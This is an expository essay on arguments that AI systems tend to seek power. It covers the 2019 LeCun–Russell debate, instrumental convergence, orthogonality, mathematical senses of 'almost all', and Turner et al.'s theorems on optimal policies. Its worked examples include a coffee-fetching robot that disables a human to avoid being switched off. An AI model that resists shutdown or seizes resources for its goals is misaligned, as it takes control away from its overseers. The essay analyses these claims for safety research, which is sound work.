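# Existence Proofs and Typicality Claims in Arguments about Power-Seeking AI

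## Three kinds of claim about possible AI systems

In AI risk research, power-seeking means choosing actions that leave an agent able to achieve a wider range of goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Several well-known arguments hold that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their builders intended, because power helps with most goals. Critics often respond by describing a system that would not seek power. Much of the disagreement is about the word "most" and what a single well-behaved system can prove against a claim that uses it.

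A public comment thread from 2019, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, is a good example. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, had posted an opinion piece he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal, so an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown unless its designers did something special to prevent it. LeCun answered that simple terms in the objective would avoid this behaviour. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that nobody would have a reason to leave out the brakes.

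Olds and LeCun can both be right. Suppose that an AI system could have any of 1,000 goals, and that 990 of them give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Olds is then correct that almost any goal gives the system such a reason, and LeCun is correct that a builder can find one of the ten that don't. LeCun also predicted that builders would pick one of those ten, but these numbers don't show whether they would.

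A universal claim is that every system of some kind has a property. One exception refutes it. An existence claim is that at least one such system has the property. A single example proves it, and to refute it an opponent has to show that no system of the kind could have the property. A typicality claim is that most systems of the kind have the property. It allows for exceptions, so an opponent has to show that they make up at least half of the total, which requires the two sides to agree on how to count or weigh the systems.

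| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of finding one capable agent that accepts shutdown | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every capable agent avoids shutdown | Refutes it | One exception |
| Typicality | Most capable agents avoid shutdown | Leaves it standing | Evidence that, on the stated weighing, at least half do not |
| Existence | At least one capable agent accepts shutdown | Proves it | A proof that no capable agent could |

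The participants in the 2019 debate moved between these claims without saying so. LeCun quoted an interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had said that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve its own existence. Taken literally, this is a universal claim, and the goal of switching oneself off refutes it. In the thread itself, Russell made an existence claim, which is much easier to defend. He pointed out that one can construct a toy environment in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee will disable a human who might switch it off, as part of its best plan. This example is enough to refute the idea that dangerous behaviour requires a built-in lust for power. Zador then made a typicality claim. He thought the scenarios in which killing people is the best plan were probably close to "a set of measure 0", a mathematician's phrase for a negligible set.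 He compared Russell's robot to someone who, when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, offers 642 and −638, which is a correct but unlikely answer. Neither man said which scenarios should be counted or how to count them.

### Rewards, policies and goals

Russell's toy environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent's surroundings in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the usual setting as one in which the agent follows an endless path through a finite set of states and aims to maximise a discounted sum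 of rewards:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states along the path, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of this sum.

Russell gave no numbers, but a small version of his example can supply them. Suppose the robot can fetch the coffee at once, which takes one step and fails with probability p because the human switches the robot off. Or it can spend one step pressing a button that disables the human, and then fetch the coffee without risk. Delivering the coffee gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other state has reward 0. Fetching at once is worth γ(1 − p), while pressing the button first is worth γ². The optimal policy therefore presses the button whenever p is greater than 1 − γ, which for γ = 0.99 means a shutdown risk above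 1 per cent. Without discounting (γ = 1), any risk above zero is enough, which matches Russell's remark that the probability could be as small as one likes.

Now change one number, and give the state in which the human is disabled a reward of −c. Pressing the button first is then worth γ² − γc. With γ = 0.99 and a 5 per cent risk of shutdown, any penalty c above 0.04 makes immediate fetching the better plan. LeCun's safeguard thus exists in the very environment that contains Russell's dangerous robot. Each reward function proves an existence claim, and the pair leaves open what share of all reward functions would lead to the button. (Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that a realistic objective would need too many such caveats for anyone to write them all in. That is a serious objection to the remedy, though not to the example.)

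The robot's final goal here is coffee, which it values for its own sake. Disabling the human is an instrumental goal, a means to the coffee, and in the original version the robot gets no reward for anything that happens to the human. Philosophers usually represent final goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome much as a reward function does to each state. The utility function does not have to assign separate value to instrumental goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. The passengers on a plane all bought tickets, but that does not mean they enjoy buying tickets.

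### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, including power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume the following year. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so his claim allows exceptions.

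Omohundro's stock example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this argument. But the argument concerns only one goal. Extending it to most goals requires the further premise that, for most goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asserted outright a general claim about resources, that more space, time, matter and energy help with "almost all goals".

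He also listed exceptions to a related drive, the protection of one's own utility function. One was a system whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. Such a system does best by rewriting itself. Omohundro thought this obscure and probably not something anyone would want to design. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about designers and doesn't help in counting possible systems. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he proposed countering the harmful drives by putting prosocial terms into the utility function, which is close to LeCun's remedy. LeCun's brakes are therefore no counterexample to Omohundro, whose definition already allowed for them. The two disagree about how reliably anyone will fit them.

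The best-known wording of the thesis comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It states that certain instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them would raise the chances of achieving the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. "A wide range" is weaker than it may seem, because a varied set of goals can still be a small share of all goals. For example, a library can hold books in a wide range of languages while nearly all of its books are in English. Just before the formal statement, however, Bostrom wrote that some objectives are useful for "almost any final goal", which is a typicality claim. Both wordings have circulated since, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes further, even stronger versions.

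Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is conditional. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can act to promote that goal if it still exists, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. An agent lacks this reason when those conditions don't hold. For example, a software agent that can make exact copies of itself may have little need to preserve any particular copy.

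LeCun made a similar point when he remarked that the robot loses its interest in survival once the coffee has arrived. Bostrom had already considered goals that can be completed in this way. An agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources after the thirty-second, to keep checking that it had really made 32, so long as acquiring them had no downside for the agent and no other action had higher expected utility. Both examples describe agents that could exist, but they do not show how many limited goals work like the coffee and how many like the paperclips.

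### Orthogonality and the space of possible minds

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that for nearly every combination of intelligence level and final goal, at least one possible agent has both. For example, a superintelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. The essay *General purpose intelligence* narrows the question to whether highly intelligent agents with any given goal can exist, since one can always make an agent stupider.

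Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explicitly limits the thesis to the claim that at least one agent with a given goal exists somewhere in the design space, and does not extend it to every architecture. The article contrasts this with "inevitabilist" views, such as the view that any AI built to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. Those views are universal claims, so one possible paperclip maximiser is enough to refute them. By the same reasoning, a benevolent superintelligence is also possible. The thesis therefore refutes both the complacent view that a superintelligence must be benevolent and the fatalistic view that it cannot be, but it does not help a pessimist show that dangerous agents are typical.

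Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible. The word "orthogonal" can also suggest statistical independence, which would mean that an AI system's intelligence carried no information about its likely goals. But independence is a property of a probability distribution, and the thesis does not contain one. It would still be true if 999 in every 1,000 highly intelligent systems that people ever built turned out to be benevolent, or if none did. Bostrom also notes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice, and that a system devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. This last claim is about engineering and needs its own evidence.

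One common argument for orthogonality appeals to the number of possible minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave it in 2008. He considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are roughly two to the trillionth power such minds. This gives the claim that they all have some property that many chances to be false, and the claim that at least one has it just as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that one should resist claiming that all minds have a property or that none do.

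This seems right as a warning, though "chances" is a loose word, because the possibilities are not independent trials and some universal claims hold however many there are. For example, no program in Yudkowsky's space can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. The number of possibilities does shift the burden of proof to anyone who asserts that all minds behave in some way. They need a reason that applies to every possible mind, and being unable to imagine an exception is not such a reason.

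We can't infer what typical minds are like from the number of possible minds. Suppose that all but 2^(1,000,000,000,000 − 100) of the minds in the space seek power. The exceptions are then too numerous to write out in ordinary digits, yet they make up fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the total. With different numbers, the exceptions could be the majority. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* accepts this and leaves room for claims about properties that most mind designs might have. It adds, in a claim Olds and LeCun could both have accepted, that if a usual property is unwelcome, the size of the space offers hope of finding a special design that lacks it.

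### What "most" leaves open

Any claim about "most" cases in this debate raises three questions: what population it covers, how the members are weighted, and whether that weighting matches the way real systems come about. The Arbital article on instrumental convergence is unusual in trying to answer the first. It takes all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, keeps those that can serve as tractable utility functions, and counts a strategy as convergent if at least 90 per cent of them appear to call for it. Nobody has carried out the count, so whether a strategy reaches 90 per cent is a matter of intuitive judgement, but the article does define a specific population.

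How the programs are weighted still matters a great deal. If each program counts once, long programs far outnumber short ones. Before the filtering, half of all the bit strings in that range are exactly 1,000 bits long, and only about one in a thousand has 990 bits or fewer. If instead each length receives the same total weight, which favours simple goals, the strings of 990 bits or fewer receive about 99 per cent of it. A strategy that suited only long, intricate goals could therefore be nearly universal under the first weighting and rare under the second.

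Arbital explicitly makes no prediction about the real systems a laboratory will build. The article gives the example of someone who treasures a particular oak tree and will not cut it down for timber, no matter how many other possible goals would recommend doing so. Neither engineers nor training processes draw utility functions at random from a list of bit strings, so a weighing of possible goals that ignores how systems are produced may be correct about those goals but badly wrong about the systems people end up running.

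## What mathematicians mean by "almost all" and "generic"

Mathematicians use several exact notions of "almost all", and Zador's phrase "a set of measure 0" comes from one of them. The notions agree on simple examples but give opposite answers on others, so a claim about most goals or most minds can be true under one notion and false under another.

### Counting, density and measure

In a finite set, "most" usually means more than half of the members, with each member counting once. For example, most whole numbers from 1 to 100 are not prime, because only 25 are.

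Counting does not work for comparing infinite sets in this way. Every whole number can be paired with its square, so by that standard there are as many squares as whole numbers. Number theorists instead use natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that have a property. Squares make up 0.1 per cent of the numbers up to a million and 0.0001 per cent of those up to a trillion. The share approaches zero, so in the sense of density almost all whole numbers are not squares.

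Density depends on the order in which the numbers are listed. The list 1, 2, 4, 3, 9, 5, 16, 6, …, which alternates squares with non-squares, contains every whole number exactly once, but half of its entries are squares. Some sets have no density. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up one ninth of the numbers up to 999,999 and about five ninths of those up to 1,999,999, and their share keeps rising and falling between these values as the range grows.

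No list can contain all the real numbers, so mathematicians compare sets of them by length. The standard tool is Lebesgue measure, which extends length from intervals to far more complicated sets, and does the same for area and volume. A null set is a set of measure zero, meaning that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it.

The fractions form a null set. We can list them and, for any length ε > 0, however small, cover the first fraction with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. The total length of these intervals is at most ε. Almost all real numbers are therefore irrational.

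A property holds almost everywhere, or on a set of full measure, if its exceptions form a null set. When the measure is a probability, the property holds with probability 1, which is a much stronger claim than saying it holds in a bare majority of cases. Exceptions can still exist, and in this case every interval contains infinitely many of them.

### Open, dense and comeagre sets

Topologists can call a set large without measuring it, for example because it is open and dense. A set of real numbers is open if each member has some interval around it that lies wholly inside the set, and dense if every interval contains a member. The real numbers other than zero form an open and dense set. If the numbers with some property form such a set, a small enough change to any of them preserves the property, and an arbitrarily small change can give the property to a number that lacks it.

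An open and dense set can still be tiny. The intervals that covered the fractions form such a set, since they contain every fraction but have a total length of at most ε. *Prevalence*, a 1992 article by Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, gives a less artificial example from the mathematician Vladimir Arnold. A point moves round a circle, and each step takes it from x to x + ω + ε sin x. For every ε between 0 and 1, the values of ω that give the motion a stable repeating cycle form an open and dense set. But the total length of that set shrinks to zero as ε does, so when ε is small, a randomly chosen ω will rarely give a stable cycle.

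In topology, "generic" usually means that a property holds on a comeagre set, which is a set that contains the intersection of a sequence of open dense sets. The complement of a comeagre set is called meagre. The irrational numbers are comeagre in the real line, because removing a single rational number leaves an open dense set, and removing all of them leaves the irrationals.

René Baire proved that a comeagre set of real numbers is dense and so cannot be empty. The same is true in any complete metric space (roughly, a space with distances and no missing points), so mathematicians can prove that an object with some property exists by showing that the set of such objects is comeagre. Hunt and colleagues recount that Stefan Banach proved in this way that some continuous functions have no slope at any point. He showed that these functions form a comeagre set, and did not have to give an example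 of one or show that they are probable.

### Normal numbers and Liouville numbers

A number is normal in base 10 if, in the long run, each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal digits, each pair of digits a hundredth of the pairs, and so on for blocks of every length. It is absolutely normal if the corresponding condition holds in every base. Émile Borel introduced the idea in 1909 and proved that almost all real numbers are normal.

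This is because, under Lebesgue measure, the digits of a number between 0 and 1 behave like independent rolls of a ten-sided die. By a standard bound, the set of numbers whose share of sevens among the first n digits differs from one tenth by at least one percentage point has total length at most 2e^(−0.0002n), which is about four billionths when n is 100,000. These bounds shrink so fast that their sum over all n ≥ N goes to zero as N grows. The numbers that miss by this much for infinitely many n therefore form a null set.

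A number can also fail to be normal with a different digit, a smaller margin, a longer block or another base. *Hausdorff's forgotten proof that almost all numbers are normal* (2021) finishes the argument by combining these cases. Each kind of failure gives a null set, there are countably many kinds, and a countable union of null sets is null.

Yet the normal numbers are meagre. If you follow any finite string of digits with a run of zeros more than nine times as long, over 90 per cent of the digits are then zeros. So for each N, the numbers that reach 90 per cent zeros at some point after the Nth digit contain an open and dense set. A number that belongs to all of these sets reaches 90 per cent zeros infinitely often, so its share of zeros does not converge to a tenth and it is not normal. The set of such numbers is comeagre. *Most numbers are not normal* (2021) strengthens an earlier theorem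 by Olsen, which implies that the running digit frequencies of a generic number come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of frequencies.

The set of Liouville numbers is comeagre but has measure zero. These are irrational numbers that fractions approximate very closely, meaning that for every n, some fraction p/q with q at least 2 lies within 1/q^n of the number. One example is 0.110001000…, which has a 1 at positions 1, 2, 6, 24 and every other factorial, and zeros elsewhere. Cutting off the decimal just before a long run of zeros gives a fraction extremely close to the full number.

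We can show that these numbers are comeagre by drawing an interval around every fraction p/q that extends 1/q^n on either side. For each n, the intervals together form an open and dense set, and the Liouville numbers are the irrational numbers that lie in all of these sets. They have measure zero because the total length of the intervals between 0 and 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows. There are at most q + 1 fractions with denominator q in that range, so their intervals have a total length of at most 2(q + 1)/q^n. For n = 20, the sum over all q from 2 upwards is less than 6 millionths.

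The real line splits into the Liouville numbers, which are negligible by measure, and all the other numbers, which are negligible by category (the topological notion). A topological result alone gives no probability, so working out what a random draw would produce requires the measure.

Null sets can also differ in Hausdorff dimension, a scale on which a point has dimension 0, a line has dimension 1 and many fractals fall in between. *Borel sets which are null or non-σ-finite for every translation invariant measure* (2011) notes that the Liouville numbers have dimension 0 and the non-normal numbers have dimension 1. The exceptions to Borel's theorem therefore have the same dimension as the whole line.

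### Prevalence in spaces of functions

A function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a value at each of infinitely many points, and spaces of functions usually have infinitely many dimensions. Hunt and colleagues explain why Lebesgue measure has no useful counterpart there. Suppose that some measure, like length or volume, gave every set the same size as any shifted copy of it, and that some ball had a finite size. In three dimensions, at most 64 balls of a quarter the radius could fit inside it without overlapping, but in infinitely many dimensions, infinitely many can. These small balls all have the same size, and their total can't exceed the size of the large ball, so each must have size zero. In the function spaces mathematicians commonly use, a sequence of such small balls covers the whole space, so the whole space would have size zero too.

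They solved this by keeping a notion of null set and giving up the measure. They call a set S shy if there is a probability distribution over perturbations, confined to a compact set, such that from every starting point a random perturbation lands in S with probability zero. The complement of a shy set is prevalent. *Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which the perturbations come from a finite-dimensional space called a "probe".

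For example, almost every integrable function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a nonzero integral. If we add a constant c to any integrable function f, the integral of the sum is the integral of f plus c, which equals zero for exactly one value of c. A single value has length zero, so the functions whose integral is zero are shy. Almost every continuous function also has no slope at any point, but the proof is harder and needs a two-dimensional probe.

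In spaces with finitely many dimensions, the shy sets are exactly the null sets, so prevalence extends "almost everywhere". Other extensions exist, and an addendum to *Prevalence* lists related work, some of it with different notions of "almost everywhere". A set can be prevalent, shy or neither, but prevalence cannot be used to state that 70 per cent of functions have a property. That requires choosing a particular probability measure on the functions and defending the choice.

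### How the description changes "most"

Many people would assign probabilities by the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. This works well for the faces of a die, but with continuous quantities it can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are described.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. If equal ranges of side length are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a metre is 1/2. But one could equally well describe the cubes by the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 1 square metre. A side shorter than half a metre means an area below 1/4, so if equal ranges of area are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If equal ranges of volume are equally likely, it is 1/8. Whether most cubes have sides longer than half a metre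 therefore depends on whether equal weights go to ranges of length, area or volume.

"Almost all" depends less on the choice of coordinates than "most" does. Hunt and colleagues point out that null sets remain null under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. For example, cubes with sides of exactly half a metre form a null set whether cubes are described by side length, face area or volume.

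A more drastic change of measure can still reverse which numbers count as "almost all". *Normal numbers from Steinhaus viewpoint* (2008) generalises Borel's theorem to numbers whose digits have unequal probabilities. Suppose each decimal digit is a 7 with probability 0.91 and each of the other nine digits has probability 0.01. Under this measure, almost all numbers consist of 91 per cent sevens, and the numbers Borel called normal form a null set.

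Joseph Bertrand published the classic example of the problem in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It is longer exactly when its midpoint lies less than 1/2 from the centre. Bertrand gave three methods of drawing the chord:

- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If one corner of the triangle sits at one of the points, the other point has to fall on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
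- Pick a random radius and a random distance along it, and draw the chord at a right angle to the radius there. The distance is below 1/2 with probability 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The inner circle of radius 1/2 has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All of these methods treat every direction alike, so rotational symmetry cannot decide between them. They differ in how far the midpoints tend to lie from the centre, which a rotation does not change. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem has further symmetries. If someone throws long straws at the circle from far away, the answer should not change when the circle is slightly larger or a little to the left. Only the random-radius method meets this condition, so Jaynes's answer was 1/2. That answer is right for thrown straws, but if someone instead marks two random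 points on the rim and draws a line between them, the correct probability of a long chord is 1/3.

On a finite set or a circle, if symmetries can carry any possibility to any other, the uniform probability measure is the only one they leave unchanged. If the symmetries connect possibilities only within separate groups, they fix the relative weights inside each group but not how much weight each group gets. The best-known theorems on power-seeking compare reward functions within such groups, which is the idea behind an orbit majority. On the whole real line, shifts can carry any number to any other, but the only measures they leave unchanged are length and its multiples. The line has infinite length, so it has no uniform probability measure.

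Even when a symmetry singles out one measure, one has to check that the actual process has that symmetry. In the cube example, the factory's machinery determines which measure is correct, and the principle of indifference is at best a guess about that machinery.

### Typical objects and constructed objects

People seldom obtain the objects they use by drawing them at random. Boolean functions, from computer science, illustrate the difference this makes. A Boolean function takes n bits, each 0 or 1, and returns a single bit. It is defined by its output for each of the 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions, or 2^1,048,576 when n = 20.

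In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most Boolean functions can't be computed by small circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. He worked with relay circuits, but the same argument applies to circuits made of logic gates. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 bits. In a circuit that computes one of them, each gate applies one of 16 operations to two wires, which come from the 20 inputs or from other gates. With 30,000 gates there are at most (16 × 30,020²)^30,000 circuits, or about 2^1,012,416, so fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the functions has a circuit that small. In general, most Boolean functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, which grows exponentially with n.

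Most functions that people use need far fewer gates. For example, 19 gates are enough to tell whether 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s. Programmers and engineers want functions that they can describe and that are practical to run, and these are a vanishingly small fraction of all functions.

Shannon's count does not identify any particular function that needs a large circuit. For decades, the best proven lower bounds on general circuits for an explicit, efficiently computable function grew only linearly with input length. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a paper that goes beyond this for element distinctness, the task of checking whether all the items in a list differ. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) derives the consequence for ordinary circuits in computer-checked form. For an input of m bits, in the list sizes that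 the theorem covers, the number of gates must grow at least as fast as m(log m)^η, where η is an unknown positive constant. The audit also constructs a circuit for the task with at most 4m² gates. The new lower bound is therefore only slightly above linear, and element distinctness still needs far fewer gates than Shannon's typical function.

The permanent is a similar case in algebra. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, like the determinant but without the minus signs. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it with polynomially many gates in n, the number of rows. Counting arguments show that typical polynomials of comparable size are hard to compute, but nobody could prove this for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both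 released proofs on 23 November 2026. Their lower bounds are more than polynomial but less than exponential, while the best known method takes about 2^n steps.

The easiest way to get a real number that is certainly normal is to construct one. In 1933 David Champernowne did this by stringing together the whole numbers to form 0.123456789101112…, which is normal in base 10. Proving that a familiar constant is normal is much harder. *Normal numbers from Steinhaus viewpoint* still listed the normality of √2 as an open problem 99 years after Borel's theorem. In 2006 Isaac reduced a weaker property, that 0 and 1 are equally common in the binary digits of such square roots, to a condition on binary expansions. Stephan (2026), in *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false*, proved that the condition fails, so the property can't be proved this way.

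The same gap between typical and familiar numbers appears with the irrationality exponent. A number's exponent is the least upper bound of the powers ν for which infinitely many fractions p/q come within 1/q^ν of it. Liouville numbers have an infinite exponent. Almost all real numbers have exponent 2, which follows from the same sum of interval lengths that shows the Liouville numbers are a null set. For π, a proof came only in autumn 2026, from OpenAI, as Cook (2026) describes in *Irrationality exponent of π*. Some simply defined constants are exceptions, such as Cahen's constant, which has exponent 3.

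Knowing that a property is typical therefore doesn't by itself tell us whether a particular object has it. π turned out to be typical in the one respect that OpenAI settled, whereas the parity function is highly atypical in how much computation it needs. Almost all real numbers are irrational, but every number that a computer stores in ordinary floating-point form is a fraction and so belongs to the null set of exceptions. A theorem about almost all objects supports a prediction about a particular object only to the extent that the process that produced the object resembles a random draw from the measure in the theorem.

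### Checking a genericity claim

Readers can check four things about a claim that "most" or "generic" objects have a property: which space the objects belong to, whether the claim uses counting, a measure or a topology to define "few" exceptions, how large the set of exceptions is, and whether an object with the property keeps it under small changes.

| Claim | Space | Structure | Exceptions | Does the property survive small changes? |
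|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all real numbers are normal | The real line | Lebesgue measure | A null set, but comeagre and of dimension 1 | No. There are non-normal numbers arbitrarily close to every normal one |
| A generic real number is a Liouville number | The real line | Topology | A meagre set, but of full measure | No. There are other numbers arbitrarily close |
| Most Boolean functions of 20 bits need more than 30,000 gates | A finite set of functions | Counting | Fewer than one in 2^36,000 | Nearly always. Changing one output changes the number of gates needed by at most 20 |
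| Almost every integrable function has a non-zero integral | A space with infinitely many dimensions | Prevalence | A shy set | Yes. A small enough change to the function keeps the integral away from zero |

Russell's coffee robot can be used to check Zador's "set of measure 0" in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5 per cent risk of shutdown, the robot disables the human whenever the penalty c for doing so is below 0.04. If the space is all penalties from 0 to 1, measured by length, the penalties at which the robot disables the human form an interval, so their measure is not 0. A small change in c doesn't alter the robot's choice unless c is close to 0.04. Zador was speaking of scenarios in general and may have had a different space in mind, but he would need to specify which one.

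How often the robot behaves badly also depends on the measure. If c is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot disables the human in 4 per cent of cases. If c is instead distributed log-uniformly between 0.0001 and 1, so that each tenfold range is equally likely, it does so in 65 per cent.

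## "Most reward functions": the theorems on optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned the informal claim that power helps with most goals into theorems. They fix an environment and consider every possible reward function over its states. They sort these reward functions into groups and count within each group, so they don't have to justify choosing a particular probability distribution over them.

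### Visit distributions and POWER

The theorems begin with a Markov decision process that has no rewards yet. Each policy produces a pattern of visits to the states. The state visit distribution of a policy π from a starting state s records this pattern as a list with one entry per state:

f(π, s) = the expected value of e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

Here e(x) is the list with a 1 for state x and a 0 for every other state, so each entry of f is the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose an agent at x can either stay there or alternate between x and a neighbour y. With γ = 0.9, staying gives 10 discounted visits to x, and alternating gives about 5.26 to x and 4.74 to y. An agent at a terminal state can never leave, so the only possible result is 10 discounted visits to that state.

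A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by that state's reward. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest value that any available visit distribution gives. The visit distributions at a state therefore represent all the agent's options there, and the reward function determines which are best. Some options are never the only best choice. For example, an agent that could stay for good at either of two states never does better by alternating between them.

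Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, which they write in capitals, as a normalised average of optimal value:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E averages over reward functions R drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change. The discount weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the remaining sum into an average reward per step.

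Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has POWER 1/2, the expected value of one draw. If the agent's only options are to move in one step to either of two states and stay there, its present state has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. With k such states, its POWER is k/(k + 1). An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER.

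These figures depend on the distribution. If every reward function in it rewards only the terminal state, that state has the highest POWER. A claim that agents tend to seek POWER therefore has to cover many distributions.

### The orbit of a reward function

A permutation of a reward function changes which states get which rewards but keeps the same set of numbers. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permuting it can produce.

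Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. They reduce the game to three end states: immediate death, a cherry and an apple. Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach either fruit. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and that the utilities of the end states are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

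| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Stay alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | No |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | No |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Yes |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Yes |

Four of the six favour staying alive. The 10 falls on each end state twice, and two of the three end states require survival.

Adding states that the agent only passes through does not change the share. With one such state and a fourth number, the orbit has 24 members. The number assigned to the extra state does not affect the agent's choice. For each of the four numbers that could go there, two of the six arrangements of the other three make death optimal, which gives 8 out of 24, again a third.

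Distributions over reward functions have orbits too. Suppose the reward for death is uniform between 0 and 2, while the rewards for the cherry and the apple are uniform between 0 and 1. This distribution's orbit has three members, because the wider range can belong to any of the three end states. A single reward function counts as a distribution that always produces that function.

### What the theorems state

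Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution 𝒟 over reward functions, such as the probabilities that two different actions are optimal. Definition 6.5 of the paper says that f₁(𝒟) ≥most f₂(𝒟) when, in every orbit,

the number of members with f₁ > f₂ is at least the number of members with f₁ < f₂.

This is an orbit majority. Turner and colleagues compare it to an election in which each member of the orbit casts one vote and the favoured option wins or ties.

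Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, that an agent could take in the same state s. Let F(a) be the set of visit distributions available after a, let F(a′) be the set available after a′, and let P(a) be the probability that a is optimal. F(a) contains a copy of F(a′) if swapping certain pairs of states turns every member of F(a′) into a member of F(a). The proposition then says that, for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1,

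P(a) ≥most P(a′).

This part of the proposition requires that the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, in s. If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a also seeks at least as much POWER as a′, again in the sense of an orbit majority.

The proof uses the swap that defines the copy. Suppose a reward function makes a′ worth V and a worth v, where v < V. If the rewards are swapped in the same way as the states, a becomes worth at least V, because F(a) contains the copy. Whatever a′ can achieve after the swap, a could achieve before it, so a′ is now worth at most v. The swap therefore turns every reward function that favours a′ into one that favours a. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many members of the orbit favour a as favour a′.

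On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave the example of ringing a friend before going shopping. You can ask them for a lift or tell them that you hate them. After the insult you can still do everything else, but you have lost the lift. Your remaining options are a copy of some of those you would otherwise have had, so asking for the lift tends to be optimal. Turner called this requirement "pretty delicate" because the copy has to be exact.

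Theorem 6.13 covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which is the case γ = 1. For them, what matters about a policy is its recurrent state distribution, the share of time that it spends in each state in the long run. Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about, and let P(D) now be the probability that some optimal policy ends up in D. If D contains a copy of D′, and neither set involves any state that appears in the agent's other undominated long-run options, then

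P(D) ≥most P(D′).

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x in which the agent can stay for good. If there is at least one other such state, then

P(all long-run options except x) ≥most P(x).

If there are at least three such states in total, the reverse inequality fails. This addition is an existence claim, because it means that in at least one orbit, strictly more members favour the other options than favour x.

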